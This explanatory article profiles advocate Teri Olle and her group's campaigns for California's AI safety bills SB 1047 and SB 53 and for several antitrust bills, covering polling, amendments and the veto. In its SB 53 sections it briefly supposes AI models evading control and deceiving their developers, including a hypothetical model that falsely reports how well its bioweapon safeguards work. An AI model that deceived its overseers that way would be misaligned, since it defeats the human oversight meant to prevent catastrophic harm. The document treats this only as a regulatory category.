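# Teri Olle and Economic Security California's campaign for SB 53 and CalCompute

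## Who Teri Olle is and what her organisation does

Teri Olle is a California policy advocate and an attorney by training. She leads the state campaigns of Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), an economic justice group. ESCAA backed two state bills on advanced artificial intelligence, SB 1047 and SB 53. Both combined safety rules for the largest AI developers with CalCompute, a proposed public computing service. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. ESCAA responded to each decision with a statement from Olle, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) and *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

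The safety rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The bills identify these models mainly by how much computing power went into training them. The industry calls this power "compute", a term that also covers the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the processing time. Few organisations can afford enough compute to train a frontier model. Olle said in a statement for Economic Security California Action (2024) that CalCompute would serve researchers, academics and startups "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest". The simplest explanation of why a campaigner on household incomes took up AI law is that if only a handful of companies can pay for compute, those companies decide what the technology is for.

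Olle's earlier career was in law and then issue advocacy, and none of it concerned computers. The notes to a 2024 podcast interview, *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, list her work on state and local efforts to ban toxic chemicals and pesticides, reduce hunger and bring more women into politics. She also helped found a political action committee that promotes parents' views in local politics, and she served as board president of Emerge California, which trains Democratic women to run for office.

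Olle's titles are confusing because her organisation has several names. The Economic Security Project is the national body, and Economic Security California is its operation in the state. ESCAA, which works on bills, is affiliated with both Economic Security California and the national Economic Security Project Action. The podcast notes list Olle as California campaign director for Economic Security Project Action. ESCAA's statements list her as director through 2024 and 2025, and as vice president by March 2026. A staff list online in August 2026 gives her title as "Vice President of States Strategy", which suggests her role extends beyond California, though ESCAA was still calling her its vice president at the end of that month.

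### From cash to monopoly to AI

Much of the organisation's work has been about giving people money. It campaigns for guaranteed income, which is regular cash that recipients can spend as they like. According to Economic Security Project's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, the organisation worked with Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, on the country's first mayor-led guaranteed income trial. It now counts 130 such pilots, more than 30 of them in California, with 40,000 recipients in total. It also says it helped triple California's tax credits for low-paid workers and parents of young children in 2019. It runs a scheme with Los Angeles County that connects families who qualify for credits with free help on their tax returns. These are the organisation's own figures, and other groups worked on the same causes.

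The organisation also works against monopoly, because it blames high prices for groceries, care and medicines partly on companies with too little competition. It helped to build the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of groups that campaign on corporate concentration. It also promotes public options, publicly run services that people can use alongside private ones. Its favourite example is CalRx, the state's programme for supplying affordable medicines.

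The work on AI grew out of the second of these areas. The Economic Security Project describes its work on the AI market as a fight against "Big Tech 2.0" and warns that California could repeat old mistakes by letting a few firms entrench themselves again. Its concern is who owns the technology, whereas many AI safety advocates are motivated by the risk of catastrophic accidents or misuse. Advocates with each of these concerns supported SB 1047 and SB 53.

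### What a co-sponsor does

In the California legislature, a bill's co-sponsor is usually an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps its author shape and promote it. In the United States Congress, the term refers to a legislator who signs on to a colleague's bill. The author of a California bill must be a legislator, and for both AI safety bills this was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

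A bill begins in one of the legislature's two houses, the Senate (SB) or the Assembly (AB). One or more policy committees hear it first. If it would cost the state money, it goes next to an appropriations committee, and then the whole house votes. The other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes (concurrence) before the bill goes to the governor. A bill that gets that far will probably be signed. Catalyst California's *Final 2025 legislative priorities update* reports that Newsom signed 794 bills that year and vetoed 123.

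A bill is at greater risk in committee, where there is little time for argument. At a typical hearing, each side has two lead witnesses, who speak for about two minutes each. Other supporters and opponents give only their name and organisation. A co-sponsor therefore does much of its work before the hearing, drafting the bill, recruiting allies and answering legislators' doubts. Two bills outside AI safety, which had very different outcomes, show how Olle does this work.

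### AB 325 and pricing algorithms

California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, forbids competitors from agreeing on prices. Software has made it harder to say what counts as an agreement. If rival landlords all give their data to one pricing program and charge the rent it recommends, rents may rise much as they would under a cartel, even though the landlords may never have spoken to each other. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 325 to bring such arrangements under the Act.

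ESCAA co-sponsored both AB 325 and SB 53, and Olle presented the two as one cause. In April 2025, while in Sacramento to testify for AB 325, she said in a statement for Economic Security California Action (2025) that large companies should not have a "stranglehold on AI" or use secret algorithms to rig prices. She argued that families were already struggling with rent and groceries, and that using a digital tool to break the rules does not make it legitimate.

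The bill passed the Senate's appropriations committee in August on a 5–2 party-line vote. Newsom signed it on 6 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury identifies two new prohibitions. Companies may not use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or other agreement that restrains trade, and they may not coerce another company into adopting the price or terms that such an algorithm recommends for similar products. Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reported, citing the legislative staff's analysis, that firms can still set prices with their own proprietary software.

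ESCAA's publicity described AB 325 as a ban on software that lets corporations inflate prices, but the software remains legal. *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the law may not prohibit much that the Cartwright Act didn't already, since a violation still requires either a conspiracy or coercion.

The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't account for a change in procedure that may matter more than either prohibition. Under the final text, according to the California Legislature's *AB 325* analysis, a plaintiff need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible. The complaint does not have to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. People who suspect a secret agreement rarely have proof of it when they sue, and if a judge dismisses the case at that point, they lose their chance of finding any.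 The rule also covers every complaint under the Cartwright Act, including those that don't involve algorithms.

### SB 1074 and the owner of the stadium

In March 2026 Wiener announced SB 1074, the BASED Act, with ESCAA and the startup incubator Y Combinator as co-sponsors. The bill targeted self-preferencing, in which a company that runs a marketplace favours its own goods over those of other sellers. "Owning the stadium doesn't mean that you get to rig the game," Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026).

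The bill covered platforms with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States whose owners had a market value of $1 trillion or more. Legislative staff expected that to mean five companies: Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. According to their analysis, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1074 (Wiener)* (2026), a platform could not push its own products up the search rankings, use sellers' private data to develop rival products, or stop sellers from charging less elsewhere. It also could not let an AI summary or shopping assistant systematically favour its own goods, unless it could show that it applied one neutral method to everybody. Injured businesses and consumers could sue for triple damages, and public prosecutors could also bring cases.

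Most of the legal argument was about the burden of proof. A plaintiff would not have had to show that the conduct harmed competition. The company could defend itself by proving that its conduct was necessary for some purpose that helped competition, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the harms "in the same market". The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of industry associations against the bill, pointed out that a failed federal bill on the same subject had required plaintiffs to show material harm. It also objected to the phrase "in the same market". A rule that restricts app developers in order to protect phone users might do harm in one market and good in another, and then the good might not count. That looks like a flaw in the drafting, though an amendment could have fixed it.

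Olle testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 April, and the bill passed there by 8 votes to 1. The privacy committee heard it six days later and was much less comfortable with it. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a retailer with 13 stores tells senators that customers find his business through a free Google listing and that he fears losing it. Wiener and his witnesses replied that Google could keep offering its own services as long as it did not bury everyone else's. The computer scientist James Mickens added that neither privacy features nor recommendation systems technically require self-preferencing. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, had doubts about flight search. He said he avoids many online travel agencies because they sell fares that turn out not to be real, and he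 wondered whether Google would break the law by helping him avoid them. The hearing did not quite settle how a court would tell a helpful built-in feature from a rigged ranking.

When Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes asked at that hearing about the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that had studied antitrust reform, Wiener called Olle up to answer. The question was awkward for her. She had been involved in the commission's work for three years and had signed a letter advising it against special antitrust rules for technology companies, arguing that dominant firms abuse their power in every sector, but she was now backing special rules for those companies. The trade group Chamber of Progress had already accused the bill's supporters of making an "end run" around the commission, according to *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration*, by Brass,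 Swanson and colleagues.

Olle replied that the letter was about how the general antitrust statute should read. SB 1074 would instead have banned particular practices outright, and the commission had never advised against a bill of that kind. She said several people who had worked with the commission for years supported both approaches. Her distinction is sound, but it did not satisfy Reyes, who still wanted to hear what the commission thought of SB 1074.

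The committee then split 3 to 3, so the bill failed. "David lost this round to Goliath," Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026). She tied the defeat to the cost of living, saying that Amazon keeps merchants from selling below its own price, Google steers travellers to more expensive flights, and Apple takes a 30% cut from competing apps that its own apps do not pay. The complaint about Apple has some legal support because a federal court has found that practices around its app store broke California's unfair competition law. But Olle did not estimate how much these practices add to household bills, which an argument about affordability needs. Wiener told Axios that he planned to revive the proposal (*California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls*, 2026). The committee had agreed to allow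 another vote, but SB 1074 had still passed neither house as the two-year session ended in late August.

The general reform, AB 1776 (the COMPETE Act), did better. The Cartwright Act covers agreements between companies but generally not a single company's abuse of its dominance. AB 1776 aimed to close that gap in every industry, using language taken almost word for word from the commission. Aguiar-Curry again authored the bill, and ESCAA again co-sponsored it. The Senate passed it on 30 August 2026, and LAist's *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reported the governor's signature a month later.

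By then, late amendments had removed private parties' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general and district attorneys. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group that had worked on the bill for nearly four years, withdrew its support. In *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth*, it argued that the amendments had also weakened public prosecutors and left Californians "almost no way to use" the law. Olle took the opposite view. In Economic Security California Action's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026), she said the Chamber of Commerce had bet that removing one enforcement mechanism would kill the bill, and had lost. Which of them is right about the compromise will depend on how many cases the state's prosecutors bring.

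## SB 1047: the 2024 safety bill and its veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which ESCAA co-sponsored, on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required the companies that train the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It also included CalCompute and a rule on fair prices, which addressed ESCAA's concern about monopoly. The price rule was removed before the bill reached the governor.

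### What the bill required

The final text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, where that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill let the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) change the numbers of operations from 2027, but not the dollar amounts.

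A company that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have exceeded both of the bill's limits and been subject to every duty in it. If a startup then spent $2 million adapting that model to read X-rays, the startup would have had no duties as a developer, because it spent far too little on fine-tuning. A company that trained a model from scratch for $90 million would also have been exempt, however capable the model was.

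The bill covered only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill did not cover biased hiring software or deepfakes.

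Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and be able to fully shut down all copies it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

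SB 1047 would have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to check the identity of anyone buying enough compute to train a covered model.

The legal standard was "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For the $150 million model, the maximum fines would be $15 million and then $45 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that ignored its own protocol without causing either could face a court order but no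 fine.

### The rule on fair prices

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, would also have regulated prices. Anyone selling access to a covered model or running a large computing cluster would have had to publish a uniform price list and avoid unlawful discrimination or "noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access.

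*How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI* (2024), a Politico essay that the Economic Security Project reposted on its website, gives the reasoning. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing and also have their own AI products or close partnerships with AI developers. Without regulation, they could charge rivals more or give their own products better terms.

By June the bill allowed cloud companies to offer free or discounted access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers. On 15 August Wiener removed the pricing rule altogether. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, attributes the removal to feedback from startups and larger companies about "unintended consequences", which he does not describe. One likely problem is that a uniform price list would have ruled out the discounts cloud companies give startups.

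This was the only part of the bill that directly limited how the cloud companies could use their market power. Without it, the competition case for SB 1047 rested on CalCompute, which could not begin until the legislature funded it. Olle did not mention the loss in her statement on the Assembly vote or in her reply to the veto.

### What ESCAA added to the coalition

The other two co-sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on behalf of the Center for AI Safety. Both talked mainly about the dangers of AI. In the launch announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Encode Justice's president, Sneha Revanur, talked about protecting future generations from the risks of large-scale AI. Nathan Calvin of the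 Action Fund wanted California to avoid the technology's "most severe risks", but he also wanted academics and startups to have access to it.

In Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), Olle said that "the AI market is dominated by a handful of corporate actors" and argued that a public cloud would let in people with brilliant ideas for science or medicine. She also described AI developed for the public's benefit as a safeguard against the practices corporations have used to amass power.

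The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told the legislature in March that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. EFF (2024) welcomed CalCompute as a way to promote competition and fairness, but called the bill's safety rules "abstract and confusing".

### From the Senate to the governor's desk

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Olle said in a statement for Economic Security California Action that legislators were moving toward "sector-wide preventative safety measures for AI". The measures were preventative, since a developer's duties began before training did, but they were not sector-wide, because the bill exempted nearly every AI company.

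Opposition grew as the bill moved to the Assembly. In a 28 June statement for Economic Security Project Action (2024), Olle accused technology companies and their investors of using "monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway lawmakers. She said the history of the internet and social media showed that the industry would not regulate itself, because companies "simply won't put public interest above their profits".

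Some people inside the industry agreed with her about self-regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that these companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A senior safety researcher at one company told Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing for The American Prospect, that voluntary policies work until AI gets close to human level, when competitive pressure overrides them. SB 1047 still relied on companies to write their own safety protocols, but an auditor would have checked whether they followed them, and the attorney general could have sued.

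Olle's charge about money also has support. Lovely reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom, and that Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist in California for the first time. Three members of Congress from Silicon Valley who opposed the bill had received $4.2 million over their careers from technology companies, investors and their employees. These facts show that the industry had access, but not that the donations changed anyone's mind.

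"Monopoly power" is harder to defend as a description of the opposition. Startups and open-source organisations also opposed the bill, and the large AI companies were divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Microsoft took no position, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it. Y Combinator, another opponent, later co-sponsored SB 1074 with ESCAA against the technology giants, so it was probably not acting to protect monopolies.

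The amendments of 15 August addressed several of the critics' complaints. Besides the pricing rule, Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false safety certificates. He also limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic, which had refused to support the earlier version, now wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

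The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Olle urged Newsom to sign the bill so that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs and their investors" could not decide what was safe for everyone else. The Senate accepted the amendments on 29 August, and Newsom had until 30 September to decide.

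### The case against the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but in his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that the state might have to act without Congress (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate.

Training cost and the number of operations measure a model's size, not how dangerous it is. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's rules also didn't depend on what a company used its model for. They would have set strict requirements for a large model answering routine customer questions and none for a small model handling medical records. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities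 were developing.

The bill's drafting strengthens the point about size. GovOps had no power to lower the $100 million training-cost threshold, so if computing got cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen outside the law until the legislature changed the threshold.

The objection about use is less convincing for the harms this bill addressed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, argued that once a general-purpose model is public, people can put it to any use, so only the developer can act in time. He also noted that Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers, then vetoed the bill partly because it left them out. Even Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of regulating AI, feared that rules based on use would create too much paperwork for ordinary businesses.

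Companies and researchers had other complaints. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) named Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, as critics and reported that opponents found the bill's language too vague. Andrew Ng, a former leader of the Google Brain research team, said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that lawmakers should regulate actual applications. He predicted that startups would pay lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

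Ng's argument about open models matters most for Olle's case. Some companies publish their models so that anyone can download and modify them. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause critical harm, including copies that strangers had fine-tuned cheaply. Critics such as Ng thought the threat of a lawsuit would stop large companies from sharing their models with smaller ones. If they were right, the bill would have made the market less open, even though Olle promoted it as a way to open the market up.

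Calvin answered that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if an attacker could have done the same damage just as easily without it. That is a real limit, but a company would still have had to guess, before publishing, what a court would later consider reasonable.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that some opponents had misdescribed the bill's perjury provision, its shutdown requirement and the range of developers it covered.

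### Olle's reply to the veto

Olle blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". In her statement for Economic Security California Action, she said the veto left the public "at the mercy of Big Tech, hoping for self-regulation", since Congress had failed to act. She said California had also lost a chance to drive innovation by widening access to AI.

Her point about Congress is a reply to opponents who wanted to leave AI safety to the federal government, but not to Newsom, who agreed that California could act alone. Her point about access is a partial reply to the claim that the bill would hold back innovation. She did not respond to the objections about size, use, false security or open models.

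Wiener disputed one of Newsom's reasons for the veto, that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, he called that suggestion "patently absurd" because leading AI experts had helped write the bill. He added that Newsom's office could have raised its concerns while there was still time to change the text.

Olle could have defended the size threshold on the grounds that the companies that can spend $100 million on training are the ones whose power worries her. But their power is a better reason to regulate their prices than to make them test their models for biological weapons risks.

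Her explanation of the veto is plausible but unproven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Newsom had said earlier that month that the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was". That suggests lobbying could matter, but both sides were lobbying him.

### How popular was SB 1047?

Olle also said that "80% of voters nationally" supported the bill. The number comes from a YouGov poll of 1,136 registered voters commissioned by ESCAA's national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action. The affiliate publicised the poll in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), and the full results are in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The question described safety tests and "reasonable safeguards" against disasters, and gave no arguments against the bill. Given that description, 78% supported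 the bill and 12% opposed it. The 80% is the share who said Newsom should sign it when the only other choice was to reject it.

An earlier poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), used almost the same description and found 77% support in California. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for that poll.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite slant. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that the question told voters that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" and that companies might leave the state. Fines that large were possible only for developers that had spent over $100 million training a model. Olle told The American Prospect that the poll was "questionable at best and devious at worst", and pointed out that even these leading questions did not produce a majority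 against the bill. She was right about the wording, but her own side's question was also one-sided, though much less misleading.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, gave voters arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). For a September poll, it wrote the questions with Ball and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

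| Poll (2024) | Voters | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | California | None against the bill | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July | California | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | California | Only against the bill | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | National | None against the bill | 78% | 12% |
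| AIPI with Ball, September | California | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

About 60% is therefore a fairer estimate of support than 80%. That is still a clear majority, and 53% of Republicans supported the bill in the poll that Ball helped write. Support was lower when that poll named prominent people on each side, with 48% siding with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics.

The public computing centre, the part of the bill closest to ESCAA's own concerns, was less popular than the safety rules. After YouGov told voters about the centre, the share who wanted Newsom to sign the bill fell from 80% to 72%, and among Republicans from 71% to 59%. The press release gave only the 80% figure. In AIPI's July survey, 74% supported safety measures for advanced models and 54% supported a public cloud, with many undecided. When the September poll asked which danger worried people more, 54% chose bad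 actors misusing AI and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies.

Voters also had little reason to punish anyone over the bill. In the July survey, 38% did not know whether their representatives should vote for it, and 47% said a representative's support for it would not affect their own vote.

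## SB 53: the 2025 transparency law

In January 2025, just over three months after the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, a much smaller bill. Its early text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), contained only a plan for CalCompute and protection for people at AI companies who warned of serious dangers, and set no rules for how companies trained, tested or released models. ESCAA co-sponsored the bill with Encode, the youth group that had also backed SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety policy.

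### How the bill grew

California law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking. But in a joint letter that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the co-sponsors and their allies argued that few laws governed advanced AI, so an engineer might discover something very dangerous but legal. They added that AI companies' contracts often stop employees from disclosing almost anything the law does not explicitly protect.

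The committee heard the bill on 8 April 2025 and had received no opposition in time for the hearing. In a statement that day for Economic Security California Action, Olle said that protecting whistleblowers and investing in public infrastructure would let "researchers, entrepreneurs, and communities" harness AI. This is an argument for CalCompute but not for the whistleblower protections, which do not give anyone access to computers. The joint letter made a better case for those protections. The full Senate later passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

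Meanwhile, a group of experts was studying how to base AI rules on evidence, a question Newsom had raised in his veto message. He had appointed three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a critic of SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its findings on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. The report did not endorse any bill. It mainly argued that the law should make AI companies share what they know about the risks of their models, because they know more than anyone else. It compared them to tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It also recommended incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection that could cover dangers as well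 as crimes.

Wiener used the report to expand his bill, and his office announced the change on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model, and tell the attorney general about serious incidents within 15 days. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further amendments, according to its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers would have to say whether they could shut down their models, though they would not need to be able to. From 2030, they would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their own protocols. The committee chose 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

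### The September cuts

Most of the later changes to the bill weakened it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 of them and says their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest duties began from $100 million to $500 million. They also required companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments as the July version had required.

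Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. AI companies often hire outside specialists to audit their models or "red-team" them, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. These contractors may well be the first to find a danger.

The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. Under the July version, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have counted as an incident in itself. Under the final version, it counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The final version also omits the duty to say whether a model could be shut down.

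The Assembly passed the bill on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### What the law requires

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

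Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website describing how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its unreleased models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law counts only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

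The law requires the company to follow whatever framework it has written, but does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. The company can change the framework, but must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved in them. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information if they explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send a summary of any risk assessments of the models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), normally every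 three months.

All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
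- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. If the company punishes them and they sue, they need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the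 investigation.

Only the attorney general can seek fines under the transparency rules, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

### An incident, step by step

An example from Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, illustrates the fourth kind of incident. Developers put controls on their models to stop them from helping users build biological weapons. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue discovers during routine testing on 3 March that its model has been giving false reports about how well those controls work. Its engineers conclude that this has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

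The company must report to OES by 18 March, giving the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the engineers find that somebody is about to release a pathogen made with the model's help, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities.

The public would not see the report, which is exempt from California's public records law. Instead, OES must produce a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027. If the company failed to report, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. A company with $400 million in revenue would also have to report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

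The company would not have to report the false statements if they came up in a test designed to provoke deception. This exception is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to run such tests. But it may be hard to tell these tests from routine ones, and the company makes the first judgement.

### How it compares with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
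|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
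| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Fine without harm or imminent danger | No | Yes |

SB 53 is weaker in almost every row. The last row is an exception because the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer merely for breaking its own published framework. The fine is small, though, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer.

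### "Trust, but verify"

Olle made her fullest argument for the bill on the day the Assembly passed it, in Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). She said that "commonsense guardrails" fuel innovation because clear rules give the public confidence in new technology. She accused "tech titans" of "fearmongering" to delay any accountability, and said the bill would protect "generations to come". Elsewhere in the release, the organization itself says that the safety rules "codify voluntary commitments already made by leading AI companies" and set "trust, but verify" standards.

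This seems a strange thing for ESCAA to boast about. A year earlier Olle had complained that the veto left the public hoping for self-regulation, and now her organisation was praising a law built on rules that companies write for themselves. The best defence of the law came from Anthropic, an AI company that supported the bill. It told the Assembly committee that without the bill, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law also lets the state punish a company for breaking its own rules, which the state could not easily do before.

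The "verify" half is less convincing. With the audits removed, the law assigns no independent person to check whether a company follows its framework. The state must rely on company disclosures, whistleblowers and whatever the attorney general can discover. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

Olle also said the bill "implements the recommendations" of Newsom's working group. The Assembly committee said, more accurately, that the bill incorporated some of them. Dropping the audits went against the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and the revenue threshold conflicted with its warning that small companies can build powerful and risky models.

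Her description of the industry's opposition was only partly fair. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. Most of their joint letter was about details, though it also warned of "innovation chilled". They wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, and they thought $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. They also saw no reason for special whistleblower rules for one industry.

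Their main complaint was that the bill covered too few companies. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had impressed the industry, as proof that a smaller developer could build a powerful model. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. Their complaint may not have been entirely sincere, since trade groups rarely ask for more regulation, but the working group had made much the same point.

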